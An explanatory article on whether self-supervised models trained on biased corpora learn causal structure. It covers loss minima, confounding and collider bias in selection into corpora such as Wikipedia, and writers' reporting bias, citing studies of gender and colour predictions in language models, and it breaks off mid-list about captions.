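# Whether self-supervised learning on biased data recovers causal structure and abstractions

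## What self-supervised learning optimises and what recovering causes would mean

Self-supervised learning trains machine-learning models without human labels. The training procedure hides part of each item in a dataset, such as the next word of a sentence or a patch of a photograph, and adjusts the model until it predicts the hidden part well from the rest. The answers come from the data itself, so developers can train on as much text, video or sound as they can collect. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, start their training this way. The term seems to come from the computer scientist Yann LeCun. The blog post *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* quotes him as finding the older name, "unsupervised learning", misleading because the model gets a great deal of feedback from each example, though none from a human annotator.

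A body of training data, or corpus, describes some part of the world, such as the weather or the human body, called the target domain. The corpus distribution is the set of probabilities with which items and combinations of items appear in the data, and these can differ from how often the same things occur in the target domain. Even when they match, a record of what occurs together does not by itself show what causes what. Rain leads people to open umbrellas and also wets the streets, so open umbrellas predict wet streets, but closing the umbrellas would not dry the streets. A model that predicts such records well might represent rain and its effects, or only a statistical link between umbrellas and wet streets. Whether it has recovered the cause depends on what training rewards and on what counts as recovering a cause.

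### Four training objectives

Four versions of the hide-and-predict scheme are common:

- Next-token prediction: given the start of a text, assign a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.
- Masked prediction: given an item with pieces blanked out, restore the pieces.
- Contrastive learning: given two altered copies of one item and copies of other items, produce encodings (lists of numbers) that lie close together for the matching pair and far apart for the rest.
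- Latent prediction: given the visible part of an item, predict an encoding of the hidden part instead of its exact pixels or words.

Whether a model predicts pixels or encodings may affect how abstract its representations are. Dutta, Vyas and Roy (2026), in *From Alignment to Prediction*, argue that restoring exact pixels pushes a model towards low-level detail, while predicting encodings lets it drop such detail. Their experiment supports this only weakly. They trained three image models and measured their robustness to occlusion (covering part of the image). The model that predicted encodings scored 0.79, one that aligned two views of an image without contrasting them with other images scored 0.75, and one that restored pixels scored 0.55. The gap between the top two is smaller than the spread of either score, and robustness to occlusion does not measure abstraction or causal knowledge.

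Latent prediction can also fail if training adjusts both the prediction and the target encoding, because encoding every input as the same constant then gives a perfect score. Designers prevent this, for instance by not letting the training signal update the part of the network that encodes the target.

### The loss and its minimum

Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss. For next-token prediction, this is the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log q(w | s), where s is the context so far, w is the token that actually follows and q(w | s) is the probability the model gave it. With natural logarithms, the loss on a single token is 0 if the model gave the right token probability 1, and about 6.9 if the probability was 1 in 1,000.

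Write p(w | s) for the probability with which w follows s in the corpus distribution. At any one context the average loss then splits in two, with all sums running over the vocabulary:

−Σ p(w | s) log q(w | s) = −Σ p(w | s) log p(w | s) + Σ p(w | s) log [p(w | s) / q(w | s)]

The first term on the right is the entropy of the corpus at that context, which measures how unpredictable the next token is and does not depend on the model. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q. It is never negative, because the logarithm is concave and so Σ p log(q/p) ≤ log Σ q = log 1 = 0, and it is zero only when q equals p. The model with the lowest possible loss therefore predicts the conditional probabilities of the corpus. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) state this as a proposition in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, and add that the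 minimum is unique on every context the corpus contains. The divergence, averaged over contexts, is the model's excess risk, the amount by which its loss exceeds the minimum.

Nothing in this derivation refers to the world that the text describes. Wagner and Abend (2025) illustrate this with a coin in *Express Your Doubts*. To add illustrative numbers, suppose that a coin is fair but 70% of the sentences reporting a toss report heads. A model that assigns heads a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.611 on those reports, while a model that assigns the true probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.693. Training therefore pushes the model towards the frequency of heads in the sentences, even though this makes it wrong about the coin. As Wagner and Abend note, the two would match only if the corpus consisted of faithful reports that occur at the same rates as the events. They also cite Gupta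 and colleagues (2025), who found that language models generally leaned towards heads even when the prompt described the coin as fair.

The proposition covers only contexts that occur in the corpus. Predictions for a context with probability zero do not affect the loss, so the model's output there depends on its architecture and the path training took. Real models also miss the minimum on contexts that do occur, because data are limited, optimisation is imperfect and a network cannot express every distribution. For example, Saunshi and colleagues show that a model that represents each context with d numbers, where d is smaller than the vocabulary, is guaranteed to match the corpus only on d weighted sums of the word probabilities, even when it reaches the lowest loss it can.

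The other objectives have different minima, which are also properties of the corpus. Masked token prediction with the same loss leads to the distribution of the hidden tokens given the visible ones. Contrastive training, with a flexible enough model, leads to scores that reflect how much more often two views occur together than they would by chance. *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (Wang, Cai and Hong, 2026) shows that, for a given encoding, latent prediction with a squared-error loss leads only to the conditional mean of the next encoded state, not its full distribution. The best predictor is the same whatever the noise around that mean, so a predictor that fits single steps perfectly can be wrong when applied repeatedly. In one of the paper's examples, the next state is the square of the current one plus random noise with variance 1. Starting from 0, the best prediction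 for the next step is 0. Applying the predictor again also gives 0, but the true average two steps ahead is 1.

Developers usually train language models further after this stage, on examples of good answers and with rewards, which changes what the models are optimised for. Wagner and Abend point out that a model rewarded for guessing a coin toss correctly should always guess heads if heads is even slightly more likely. The result about the corpus distribution holds for pretraining, the earlier, self-supervised stage.

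### Rain, umbrellas and wet streets

*Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) defines a structural causal model as a set of variables and a set of functions that determine the values of some of the variables from the values of others. Variables without a function represent outside influences, including chance, that the model leaves unexplained. One variable is a direct cause of another if it appears in the other's function.

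A toy model with invented numbers is enough to introduce the rest of the vocabulary:

- It rains on 30% of days.
- A cleaning truck hoses the street on 10% of days, whatever the weather.
- Umbrellas are up with probability 0.9 if it rains and 0.1 if it does not (some people use them against the sun).
- The street is wet if it rained or the truck came, and dry otherwise.

The street is wet with probability 0.37 on a random day and 0.81 on a day when umbrellas are up, so a mention of umbrellas helps a model a lot when it has to complete a sentence about the street. Suppose a shop puts an open umbrella in every hand, rain or shine. This is an intervention, written do(umbrellas = up), which sets a variable from outside and cuts the link to its usual causes. In the causal model, a constant replaces the umbrella function. The rain and the truck keep their old probabilities, so the street is still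 wet with probability 0.37. Making it rain, by contrast, would wet the street for certain.

Rain is a confounder here, a common cause that makes two variables correlate although neither affects the other. Confounders can also distort real effects. In an example from Pearl and colleagues, 78% of patients who chose to take a drug recovered, compared with 83% of those who did not. Yet the recovery rate was higher with the drug than without it among both men (93% vs. 87%) and women (73% vs. 69%). The helpful drug looked harmful overall only because women took it more often and were less likely to recover whether or not they took it.

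The wet street is a collider, a common effect of two variables. Rain and the truck are independent across all days but dependent among days with a wet street. Given a wet street, the truck's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.27. Learning that it did not rain raises it to 1, and learning that it did returns it to 0.10. *Paradoxical Collider Effect in the Analysis of Non-Communicable Disease Epidemiological Data* (2018), a tutorial that uses a sprinkler instead of a truck, warns that an analyst who overlooks this could conclude that rain has a negative effect on the sprinkler. A corpus of complaints about wet streets would contain the same false dependence.

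The link between umbrellas and wet streets is a superficial correlation, also called a spurious one. It helps prediction in the corpus but fails when conditions change, because it does not reflect the mechanism. A shortcut is a decision rule that a model learns from such a correlation. The textbook chapter *Generalization, geometry, and causality* gives a well-known example from image recognition, in which networks trained mostly on cows in pastures struggle to recognise cows on beaches. The correlation is real, so someone reading an old diary is right to infer a wet street from an umbrella, and would be wrong only to use the same rule after the shop's giveaway.

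An abstraction is a higher-level variable that keeps what matters for prediction or intervention and drops the detail beneath it. "Rain" stands for some arrangement of droplets, temperatures and air currents, which the toy model can leave out because its umbrellas and streets respond only to whether it rains. "Weather" is more abstract still, covering rain, snow, wind and sun. An abstraction can greatly reduce the number of probabilities a model needs. Suppose a corpus records ten yes-or-no signs of bad weather, such as umbrellas, puddles and cancelled picnics, but never the weather itself, which is then a latent variable. A full table of the combinations takes 1,023 separate probabilities. If the signs are independent of one another once one knows whether the weather is bad, 21 are enough, one for the weather and two for each sign. But an abstraction that helps with prediction can still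 be useless for intervention, as with the instruction "make the weather bad", which doesn't determine whether the street ends up wet or only windy.

### Three questions that often go by one name

The claim that a model "understands the world" can be an answer to any of these:

1. Has the model learned the corpus distribution?
2. Does the corpus distribution match the target domain?
3. Do the variables inside the model match the causes at work in the domain?

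Learning the corpus distribution means reducing excess risk, and it is the only one of the three that training addresses directly. Excess risk is hard to read off a loss curve because the measured loss on fresh text is entropy plus excess risk, and nobody knows the entropy of human writing exactly. A lower loss therefore shows that one model is closer to the corpus distribution than another, but not how far either is from matching it.

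How well a corpus matches the domain depends on the data, so a better optimiser does not improve the match. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) describes the target of a language model as an average over the belief states of everyone who contributed text, weighted by how likely each is to contribute. Its example contributors are the Viking hero Ragnar Loðbrók and a Reddit user reviewing a coffee maker. Even if every contributor is sincere, the average may be a poor guide to a particular subject, such as coffee makers. Someone who knows how the corpus differs from the domain can correct for the mismatch, but they first need some way to learn how it differs.

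Even a perfect fit to a perfectly representative corpus would not determine the causes. In the toy model, rain brings out umbrellas and wets the street. A rival model in which umbrellas cause the rain, and the rain wets the street, can reproduce every probability in the original if its numbers are chosen suitably. This is because observation cannot distinguish a chain of causes from a common cause with two effects, as the textbook section *Probabilistic Causal Models* explains. Yet the chance of a wet street after the giveaway is 0.81 in the rival and 0.37 in the original. Predicting the result of an action is the middle of three levels of causal question, above predicting what one will observe and below working out what would have happened otherwise. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) stress in *You Are What You Eat* that two trained networks can likewise perform equally well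 on their training data but compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and so behave differently on new inputs.

The data may also contain too little information to recover some causes. In *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, Cheng and Cotterell (2026) treat a speaker's meaning as a hidden cause of the speaker's words, alongside the situation. They prove a limit on how reliably even a perfect learner with unlimited text can recover the meaning from the words alone. The limit depends on how much the situation, rather than the wording, determines the meaning. Identifiability theorems, by contrast, give conditions under which data and stated assumptions leave only one answer.

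Researchers disagree about whether a model must find the process that generated its data in order to predict that data well. Some expect that it must. *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* gives the example of predicting the next frames of a film of a falling rock, which requires a system to anticipate that the rock will stop at the ground. It argues that better predictions require a deeper understanding of the world. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that a low loss means a compact description of the data, and that representing the underlying process is a useful way to get one. *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) extends the idea to text, which it treats as the product of a whole society's interactions with its environment. Other researchers expect that a predictor needs only correlations. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) argues that ordinary language modelling mainly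 captures how tokens depend on one another, while a model of the world needs to capture the hidden state behind them. The best-known illustration of this position is a 2020 thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, which Cheng and Cotterell retell. An octopus taps an undersea cable and listens to the messages two people exchange, but never observes the world they share. Bender and Koller argue that it can therefore never learn what the messages mean.

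## How selection into a corpus creates false dependence

A corpus never holds everything in its target domain, because a text is included only if somebody writes it, somebody keeps it, and a developer puts it in the training data. When the chance of inclusion depends on the variables of interest, the corpus misrepresents the domain, which is selection bias. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017), in *Collider scope*, note that researchers accept that selection distorts how common things look, but often assume that it hardly affects associations between them. That assumption fails for the same reason that rain and the cleaning truck become dependent among complaints about wet streets. Inclusion is a common effect of the variables that influence it, and a corpus contains only the items that were included.

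*Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* describes a university that admits anyone with high academic ability, high sporting ability or both. Suppose half of all applicants have high academic ability and, independently, half have high sporting ability. Every admitted student with low academic ability must be good at sport, but only half of those with high academic ability are. A model trained on the university's records would learn to associate low academic ability with high sporting ability.

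### A worked example with biographies

Write S = 1 for an item that is in the corpus. The corpus distribution is then the distribution given S = 1.

Gender and birth year are nearly independent in the world, because about half of the people born in any year are women. A hypothetical encyclopedia covers two eras, each with 100,000 men and 100,000 women. Its editors write articles about 2% of the men in each era, 0.5% of the women in the earlier era and 2% of the women in the later one.

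| | Biographies of men | Biographies of women | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier era | 2,000 | 500 | 20% |
| Later era | 2,000 | 2,000 | 50% |

Bayes' rule gives the same figure for the earlier era:

P(woman | earlier, S = 1) = (0.5 × 0.005) / (0.5 × 0.005 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.2

Gender and birth year do not affect each other, but both affect who gets a biography, so each predicts the other among people who have one. Training rewards a model for learning this dependence, just as it rewards matching skewed reports of coin tosses. A model trained on an encyclopedia ten times as long, written by the same rules, would learn the same 20%.

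Whether the dependence is false depends on which population the corpus is meant to describe. Women were rarer among cabinet ministers in the earlier era, for example, so the rising share could be accurate for a corpus about ministers, but it is wrong as a statement about people in general.

### When independence survives

Selection does not always have this effect. Suppose the chance of inclusion is a product of one term for gender and one for era, P(S = 1 | g, w) = a(g) × b(w). Then

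P(g, w | S = 1) = [P(g) a(g)] × [P(w) b(w)] / P(S = 1)

which is again a product of one term per variable, so gender and era stay independent in the corpus. For example, let the editors write up 2% of men and 0.5% of women in the earlier era, and 4% and 1% in the later one. Women now make up 20% of the biographies in both eras. The frequencies are still wrong (20% women instead of 50%, and two thirds of the biographies from the later era instead of half), but the date no longer says anything about gender.

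Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, turn this exception into a measure of the damage. They write the log of the inclusion probability as

log P(S = 1 | X, Y) = δ₀ + δ₁X + δ₂Y + δ₃XY

and show that, for a yes-or-no outcome Y, selection multiplies the odds ratio between X and Y by exp(δ₃). The odds ratio compares the odds of Y at two values of X, and equals 1 when the two are independent. In the first encyclopedia the odds of a woman are 1 to 1 in the later era and 1 to 4 in the earlier, so the odds ratio is 4 and δ₃ is log 4, about 1.39. In the second encyclopedia δ₃ is zero.

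The sign of δ₃ gives the direction of the bias. If having both traits multiplies the chance of inclusion by more than the product of their separate effects, the traits become positively associated in the corpus. If it multiplies the chance by less, they become negatively associated, as in the university example. *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* (Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn, 2016) derives conditions for the sign in a wider class of cases, including samples selected on an effect of the collider rather than on the collider itself.

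How often real selection factorises is an empirical question, but we have no general reason to expect it. Each trait would have to multiply the chance of inclusion by the same factor whatever the value of the other, and rules of the form "notable on any one of these grounds" don't meet that condition. Gkatzionis and colleagues show that even when δ₃ is zero, if X and Y already depend on each other in the world, selection preserves the odds ratio but generally changes the ratio of the two probabilities.

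### Who gets a biography

Wikipedia, a standard part of training corpora, is a real counterpart to the invented encyclopedia. In *A cross-verified database of notable people, 3500BC-2018AD*, Laouenan, Bhargava and colleagues (2022) collected data on 2.29 million people from Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata, by their estimate one in 43,000 of all humans who have ever lived. When selection is this severe, small differences in who is included can matter a lot. *Survival of the Notable* (2024) cites their finding that women account for only 5% to 10% of the available biographies of people born in the 17th and 18th centuries. It also cites an earlier figure of 18.51% for English Wikipedia as a whole.

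Some of that gap reflects who could become a general or a professor in 1750, and some may reflect a higher bar for women. *Women Through the Glass Ceiling* (Wagner, Graells-Garrido and colleagues, 2016) tested for a higher bar by comparing the notability of men and women with Wikipedia biographies. If editors demand more of women, the women who get in should be more notable on average. They were slightly more notable, as measured by Google searches and the number of language editions that cover a person. Wagner and colleagues could not tell whether Wikipedia's editors applied the higher bar themselves or inherited it from the books and newspapers they rely on, but the distinction makes no difference for a model trained on Wikipedia.

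Selection into Wikipedia can also favour women. WIA Report's *Women Biology Faculty Are More Likely Than Their Male Peers to Have* (2026) describes a census of 5,825 biology professors at American research universities in 2024, in which 9.36% of the women and 7.47% of the men had a Wikipedia biography. *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026) reports that the trend reversed in 2022. Here too, the selection does not factorise into separate effects of gender and rank. The study found no significant difference between women and men among assistant professors, but among associate professors the rates were 3.13% for women and 0.87% for men. Women were 39% of associate professors, so these rates imply that they were about 69% of the associate professors with biographies (a figure that rests on fewer than 100 people). Correcting the corpus on the assumption that Wikipedia under-records women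 would increase the bias in this part of it.

### Filters and deduplication

Developers then select again by discarding web pages that look low-quality or offensive and removing near-duplicates. The overall chance of inclusion is the product of the chances at each step, so the δ₃ terms add up. If the chance at even one step doesn't factorise, it creates a dependence unless another step cancels it.

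Several studies have found that filters remove text by or about some groups of people more often than others. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) describes two. One found that the quality filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, favoured text from wealthier, larger and more urban schools. The other found that the word blocklist for C4, a widely used web corpus, was more likely to remove mentions of marginalised identities. *AboutMe* (2024) examined pages where website owners describe themselves and found that quality filters remove text at different rates depending on the owner's role and occupation.

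Unequal removal rates shift frequencies, but they do not by themselves create dependence. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters over samples from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions of identifiable people. The strictest filter was a classifier trained to prefer pages like those that Reddit users link to. It kept 55.4% of mentions of Western men, 57.4% of post-colonial men, 66.9% of Western women and 66.6% of post-colonial women. That raises women's share of the mentions from about 21% to 25%. But it multiplies the odds ratio between gender and origin by (0.666 × 0.554) / (0.669 × 0.574), or 0.96, which leaves the association nearly unchanged. For the other six filters, this factor is between 0.998 and 1.04.

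So for this pair of variables, the filters come close to factorising, and any false dependence must come mostly from earlier steps. However, this result covers only one coarse pair, and the method could only count people with a Wikipedia page. Filters can also change what a corpus contains about a group. Among the mentions of Western women that the toxicity filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common before filtering. For men, the occupations removed resembled the mix before filtering.

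Deduplication works differently, because an item's chance of survival depends on how many similar items there are. Common combinations lose more copies than rare ones. In the extreme, a corpus with one copy of every combination of two traits would make the traits look independent whatever their relation in the world, so deduplication can hide a real dependence as well as create a false one. The measured evidence is about the trained models, not the corpus. *FairDeDup* (2024) reports that removing half of a set of captioned images lowered overall performance by at most 0.8% but had mixed effects on gaps between demographic groups, so good average scores are weak evidence that the removal was harmless. A variant designed with those groups in mind did better on most of the fairness measures.

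### McMilin's test on language models

*Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* (McMilin, 2022) tests whether language models pick up this kind of dependence. It starts from a causal diagram in which date (or place) and gender both affect a person's access to resources, and access affects whether the person ends up in the dataset. Date and access also shape the text about the person, and gender determines the pronoun. Access is a collider because date and gender both affect it. Nobody records access, but inclusion in the dataset is an effect of it, and conditioning on an effect of a collider makes the collider's causes dependent, just as conditioning on the collider would. Date and gender therefore become dependent among the people in the dataset.

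The models were BERT and RoBERTa, which Google and Facebook trained by masked prediction. The second paper, *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (McMilin, 2022), has the fuller version of the test. McMilin blanked out the pronoun in sentences that contain no clue to gender, such as "In 1953, ___ was a teenager", and separately added up the probabilities of the male and female words among the model's top five guesses. Each point on the graph used 60 texts, which combined two sentence patterns, five verb forms and six life stages. The dates ran from 1801 to 2001, and the 20 countries were the ten lowest and ten highest in the World Economic Forum's ranking of gender equality.

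Female words became more likely relative to male ones as the date advanced and as the country's ranking improved. The slopes were comparable to those of models that McMilin had trained further to predict gendered words in Wikipedia biographies, which serve as a rough upper limit. There was no obvious trend from the base to the large version of each model, though these differ only about threefold in size. *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks*, a later version of McMilin (2022), extends the test to OpenAI models up to GPT-4 Turbo Preview. Model size made relatively little difference across a thousandfold range, while training after the self-supervised stage had the largest effect. We would expect this if the dependence is in the corpus distribution, since a larger model fits that distribution better rather than departing from it.

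The false dependence affects predictions mainly when the text contains no better evidence. McMilin put dates in front of sentences about a doctor and a patient. In "The doctor told the man that ___ would be at risk without the vaccination", the pronoun refers to the man, and changing the date moved RoBERTa-large's prediction by 0.1 percentage points. In "The doctor told the man that ___ would be on vacation next week", the pronoun refers to the doctor, whose gender is unspecified, and changing the date moved the prediction by 14 percentage points. A simulation in the third paper showed a similar pattern. Selection made two independent causes correlate, but this distorted the relation between input and label only when the input contained no cause of the label.

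These results are stronger evidence that the correlation exists than that selection caused it. McMilin had no access to the training process and drew the diagram from intuition and domain knowledge. Other causes would produce a similar slope. For instance, older English often used "he" for a person of unspecified sex, a convention that affects wording rather than who gets into the record. The closest thing to a control is a comparison in the first paper that used the names of Reddit forums instead of dates. RoBERTa's training data included pages linked from Reddit and BERT's did not, and BERT's slopes were a fifth to a tenth as large. But some forum names are gendered, the two models differ in other ways, and McMilin calls for more robust testing.

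No one appears to have published a repeat of the date-and-country test on models released in 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether current models still show the effect. Two related studies measure different things. *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025) varies the date of the training text instead of the date in the prompt. A Llama 3 model fine-tuned on books from the 1950s answered a prompt about a chief executive with a man 60% of the time and a woman 8%. Those associations existed in the 1950s, so selection isn't needed to explain them. *SPAGBias* (2026) measures the probabilities that GPT-4, Llama 3 and other models give to gendered words for 62 kinds of place, but men and women may really use those places at different rates.

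### Recovering the population from selected data

Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014) show in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* that selected data alone are enough to recover P(Y | X) if and only if S is independent of Y given X. The result assumes only a causal diagram that includes the selection step. When the independence holds, P(Y | X) = P(Y | X, S = 1). For example, if editors chose biography subjects by era alone, women's share of an era's biographies would match their share of its population, however few people the editors picked.

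The "only if" means that when the condition fails, no method works, whatever the sample size. The proof constructs two worlds that yield the same data. In the earlier era of the first encyclopedia, for example, one world could have a population that is half women, with editors writing up women at a quarter of the rate for men. In the other, a fifth of the people are women and editors write up women and men at the same rate. In both worlds, 20% of the biographies are about women, so a census could distinguish the two worlds but the biographies alone could not.

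Outside information of this kind is what reweighting needs. Bareinboim and colleagues show that if some further variable C, together with X, accounts for all the dependence between selection and Y, then

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, c, S = 1) P(c | x)

with the sum running over the values of C. The first factor comes from the selected data and the second from the whole population. Suppose that editors in the earlier era cared only about schooling, which 60% of men and 10% of women had, and wrote up 3.2% of people with schooling and 0.2% of people without. This gives the same 2,000 men and 500 women as before. Women make up 1/7 of the biographies with schooling and 9/13 of those without. A census shows that 35% of the population had schooling, so women's share is 0.35 × 1/7 + 0.65 × 9/13 = 0.5, which is correct. The biographies alone would suggest that about 90% of people had schooling.

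The alternative is to weight each item by one over its chance of inclusion, so that each woman of the earlier era counts four times as much as a man. But these chances can't be worked out from the corpus, because it doesn't contain the people the editors left out. Bareinboim and colleagues say they often can't be known. Gkatzionis and colleagues warn that analysts commonly estimate the weights with a model that has no interaction terms, even though interactions cause the bias.

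Causal effects are harder to recover because confounding and selection must be handled together. A randomised experiment removes confounding but not selection. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, people who earn more after a training programme are more likely to report their earnings, and assigning places by lottery would not change that. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) gives a two-step strategy: use the rules of causal inference to rewrite the effect in terms of ordinary conditional probabilities, then check whether the selected data determine those probabilities. If this fails, stronger assumptions about the form of the equations can sometimes make the effect recoverable. *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (2025) develops estimators for settings where extra information is available.

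A related problem, transport, is applying what was learned in one population to another. The formula is the same, except that P(c | x) now comes from the new population, but it requires the first factor to be the same in both populations. Suppose that in the later era 60% of men and 60% of women have schooling. Combining the old shares of women, 1/7 among people with schooling and 9/13 among those without, with the new schooling rate puts women at 36% of the population, when they are half of it. The old shares do not carry over because they reflect how gender affected schooling in the earlier era, which has since changed. McMilin runs into a similar problem with gender-neutral sentences and concludes that the only weight that would restore independence is zero, which amounts to ignoring the learned relation between date and gender.

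Some steps of selection into a training corpus are easier to measure than others. A developer who filters a web crawl has the pages from before and after filtering, and can measure the inclusion rate for any group that the pages identify. Nobody has a list of everything that people could have written down but did not. A census can substitute for that list when the variables are gender and birth year, but censuses cover few of the variables in a corpus of general text.

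## How writers' omissions distort what a corpus shows

The text about an item in a corpus is incomplete because writers leave out what readers will assume and mention what is unusual. For example, a recipe that calls for two bananas does not give their colour, and a novel does not record every breath its characters take. Researchers call the resulting difference between corpus and domain "reporting bias". Omission determines which properties a model learns about the items that selection, with its collider effects, leaves in the corpus.

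In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice described the underlying habit as the maxim of quantity, which is to say as much as the listener needs and no more. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, measured its effects by comparing counts from about a trillion words of web text with known facts. Phrases such as "her eyes" were about 390 times as common as phrases such as "her spleen", although almost everyone has both. "Murdered" appeared nearly four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time". Gordon and Van Durme attribute some gaps to a second habit, that people write about what interests them. In the United States in 2006, for example, motorcycles crashed about 1,200 times as often as planes, yet the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

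### Wrong frequencies and missing facts

Omission can make a cause look stronger or weaker than it is. Suppose people drop 1,000 glasses and 800 break. Writers mention the outcome for only 5% of the glasses that break, because readers would assume it, but for 40% of those that survive. The corpus then has 40 reports of broken glasses and 80 of intact ones. A model that fits those reports gives a dropped glass about a 33% chance of breaking, when the true figure is 80%.

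However, the text around the reports can contain evidence of the true frequency even when simple counts give the wrong one. Gordon and Van Durme give the example "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break", where the "but" shows that the writer expected it to break. Likewise, "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and "I hadn't slept in days" implies that they normally sleep at least daily. Training rewards a model for using such cues. For example, it will be better at filling the gap in "I dropped the glass, ___ it didn't break" if it has learned what usually happens to dropped glasses, rather than how often writers mention it.

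Other facts hardly ever appear in text. Gordon and Van Durme's examples include the facts that solid objects tend to keep their shape and colour, and that nobody can grab something out of reach. People either know these things innately or learn them by handling objects before they can talk. A model can't learn them by correcting a wrong frequency, so it would have to infer them from stories that make no sense without them, or learn them from other data, such as video. Gordon and Van Durme thought that, at worst, reporting bias might limit how much human knowledge anyone can extract from text.

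Language models seem able to learn some facts that writers leave unstated. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, compared the probabilities that five language models gave to the two sentences in each of 1,215 closely matched pairs. The models almost always preferred a teacher buying a laptop to a laptop buying a teacher, though writers rarely state that laptops can't buy things. They were above chance but less consistent when both events were possible and one was unlikely, such as a boy tutoring his nanny. Reporting bias would produce this pattern, because writers often report unlikely events and rarely impossible ones. But most of the impossible sentences had an object doing something only a person can do, so a rough rule about which nouns can be the subject of a verb like "buy" would be enough to identify them. That rule wouldn't help a model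 judge whether a boy is likely to tutor his nanny.

### Learning from what writers leave out

If writers followed Grice's maxims exactly, their omissions would themselves be evidence. Someone who has written "I have two cats" will not add "I have a cat", because the first sentence entails the second, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* turns this into a theorem about writers who balance informativeness against length. For such writers, sentence x entails sentence y exactly when

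p(xy) / p(x, end) = p(yy) / p(y, end)

Here p(xy) is the probability that a text starts with x and continues with y, and p(x, end) is the probability that it consists of x alone. The equation holds when y adds as little after x as it would after itself. A perfect model of this corpus would therefore contain the entailments even if nobody had stated one. Estimating the probabilities by counting sentences is practical only for very short sentences. Comparing four-word sentences would take about 10 billion sentences, roughly the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and comparing ten-word sentences would take 10 million times as many.

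Real writers repeat themselves more than the theorem assumes. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, applied the test to real language models and standard collections of sentence pairs. It detected entailment better than chance, but on most of the collections only with its sign reversed, because entailed sentences were more likely to come next, not less. In samples of books, news, reviews and other text, 0.2% to 1.9% of sentences stated something that the previous five already implied. Merrill and colleagues estimate that this rate would be at most about 0.001% if writers always avoided redundancy. A learner can therefore get information from omissions only if it has also learned when people omit things. Models that predicted text better generally did better on the reversed test, which suggests that they learn some of this from the text.

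### The colour of bananas

Researchers have used colour to test whether models reflect the text they learn from or the world. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of 11 colours, and compared the answers with word counts from Google's collection of digitised books. In the books, "green banana" was 4.3 times as frequent as "yellow banana". If nine in ten bananas were yellow and the rest green, writers would have to mention a green banana's colour 39 times as often as a yellow one's to produce that ratio. Writers named a colour in 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, compared with 20% for objects that come in any colour, such as shirts.

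Language models of the time ranked colours more like the books than like the crowd workers. For objects with one typical colour, their rankings had an average correlation of 0.63 with the book counts and 0.40 with the workers' ratings. Paik and colleagues concluded that training on text alone inherently limits what a model can understand.

Those models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A year later, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues ran a similar test on much larger models, including three sizes of Google's PaLM, in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022). With five worked examples in the prompt, PaLM chose the right colour for 53% of single-colour objects at 8 billion parameters, 73% at 62 billion and 81% at 540 billion. Picking the most frequent colour in the books is right for 44% of them. Across all objects, PaLM's correlation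 with human judgments rose with size from 0.53 to 0.66, while its correlation with the book counts fell from 0.62 to 0.60.

The larger models could have done this while still following the corpus distribution. Predicting the words before "banana" is a different task from predicting the words after "most bananas are", and a model lowers its loss by getting both right. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that larger models may have learned what "most" implies or memorised longer passages that state the typical colour. The effect of the worked examples fits this explanation. The largest PaLM got 81% on the single-colour objects with them and 53% without. The examples were about other objects, so they mostly helped by making the question clearer.

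A model could pass these tests without representing orange as closer to red than to blue. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that language models arrange colours much as human perception does, mainly in their early and middle layers. On two datasets of colour names, the match dropped by about 80% by the final layer, where the model predicts the next word. A test of only a model's output can therefore underestimate what the model has learned about colour.

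### What captions leave out

Pictures can supply some of what writers omit. Paik and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model trained contrastively to match images with their captions. After the same extra training on 311 of the objects, CLIP predicted the colours of objects left out of that training better than the text-only models. Its average correlation was 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the best text-only model.

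But people write captions too. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, used Grice's maxims to predict four kinds of information that captions would lack:

- Spatial relations: "a cat left of a dog" puts more weight on the cat than "a cat and a dog", and it is unclear whose left it means.
- Time: under a photo of a boy throwing a ball, it is too obvious to add that the ball will come down.
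- Number: counting six cats takes effort, and few readers care that there are exactly six.
- Negation: nobody captions a picture of a dog by saying that it contains no parrots.

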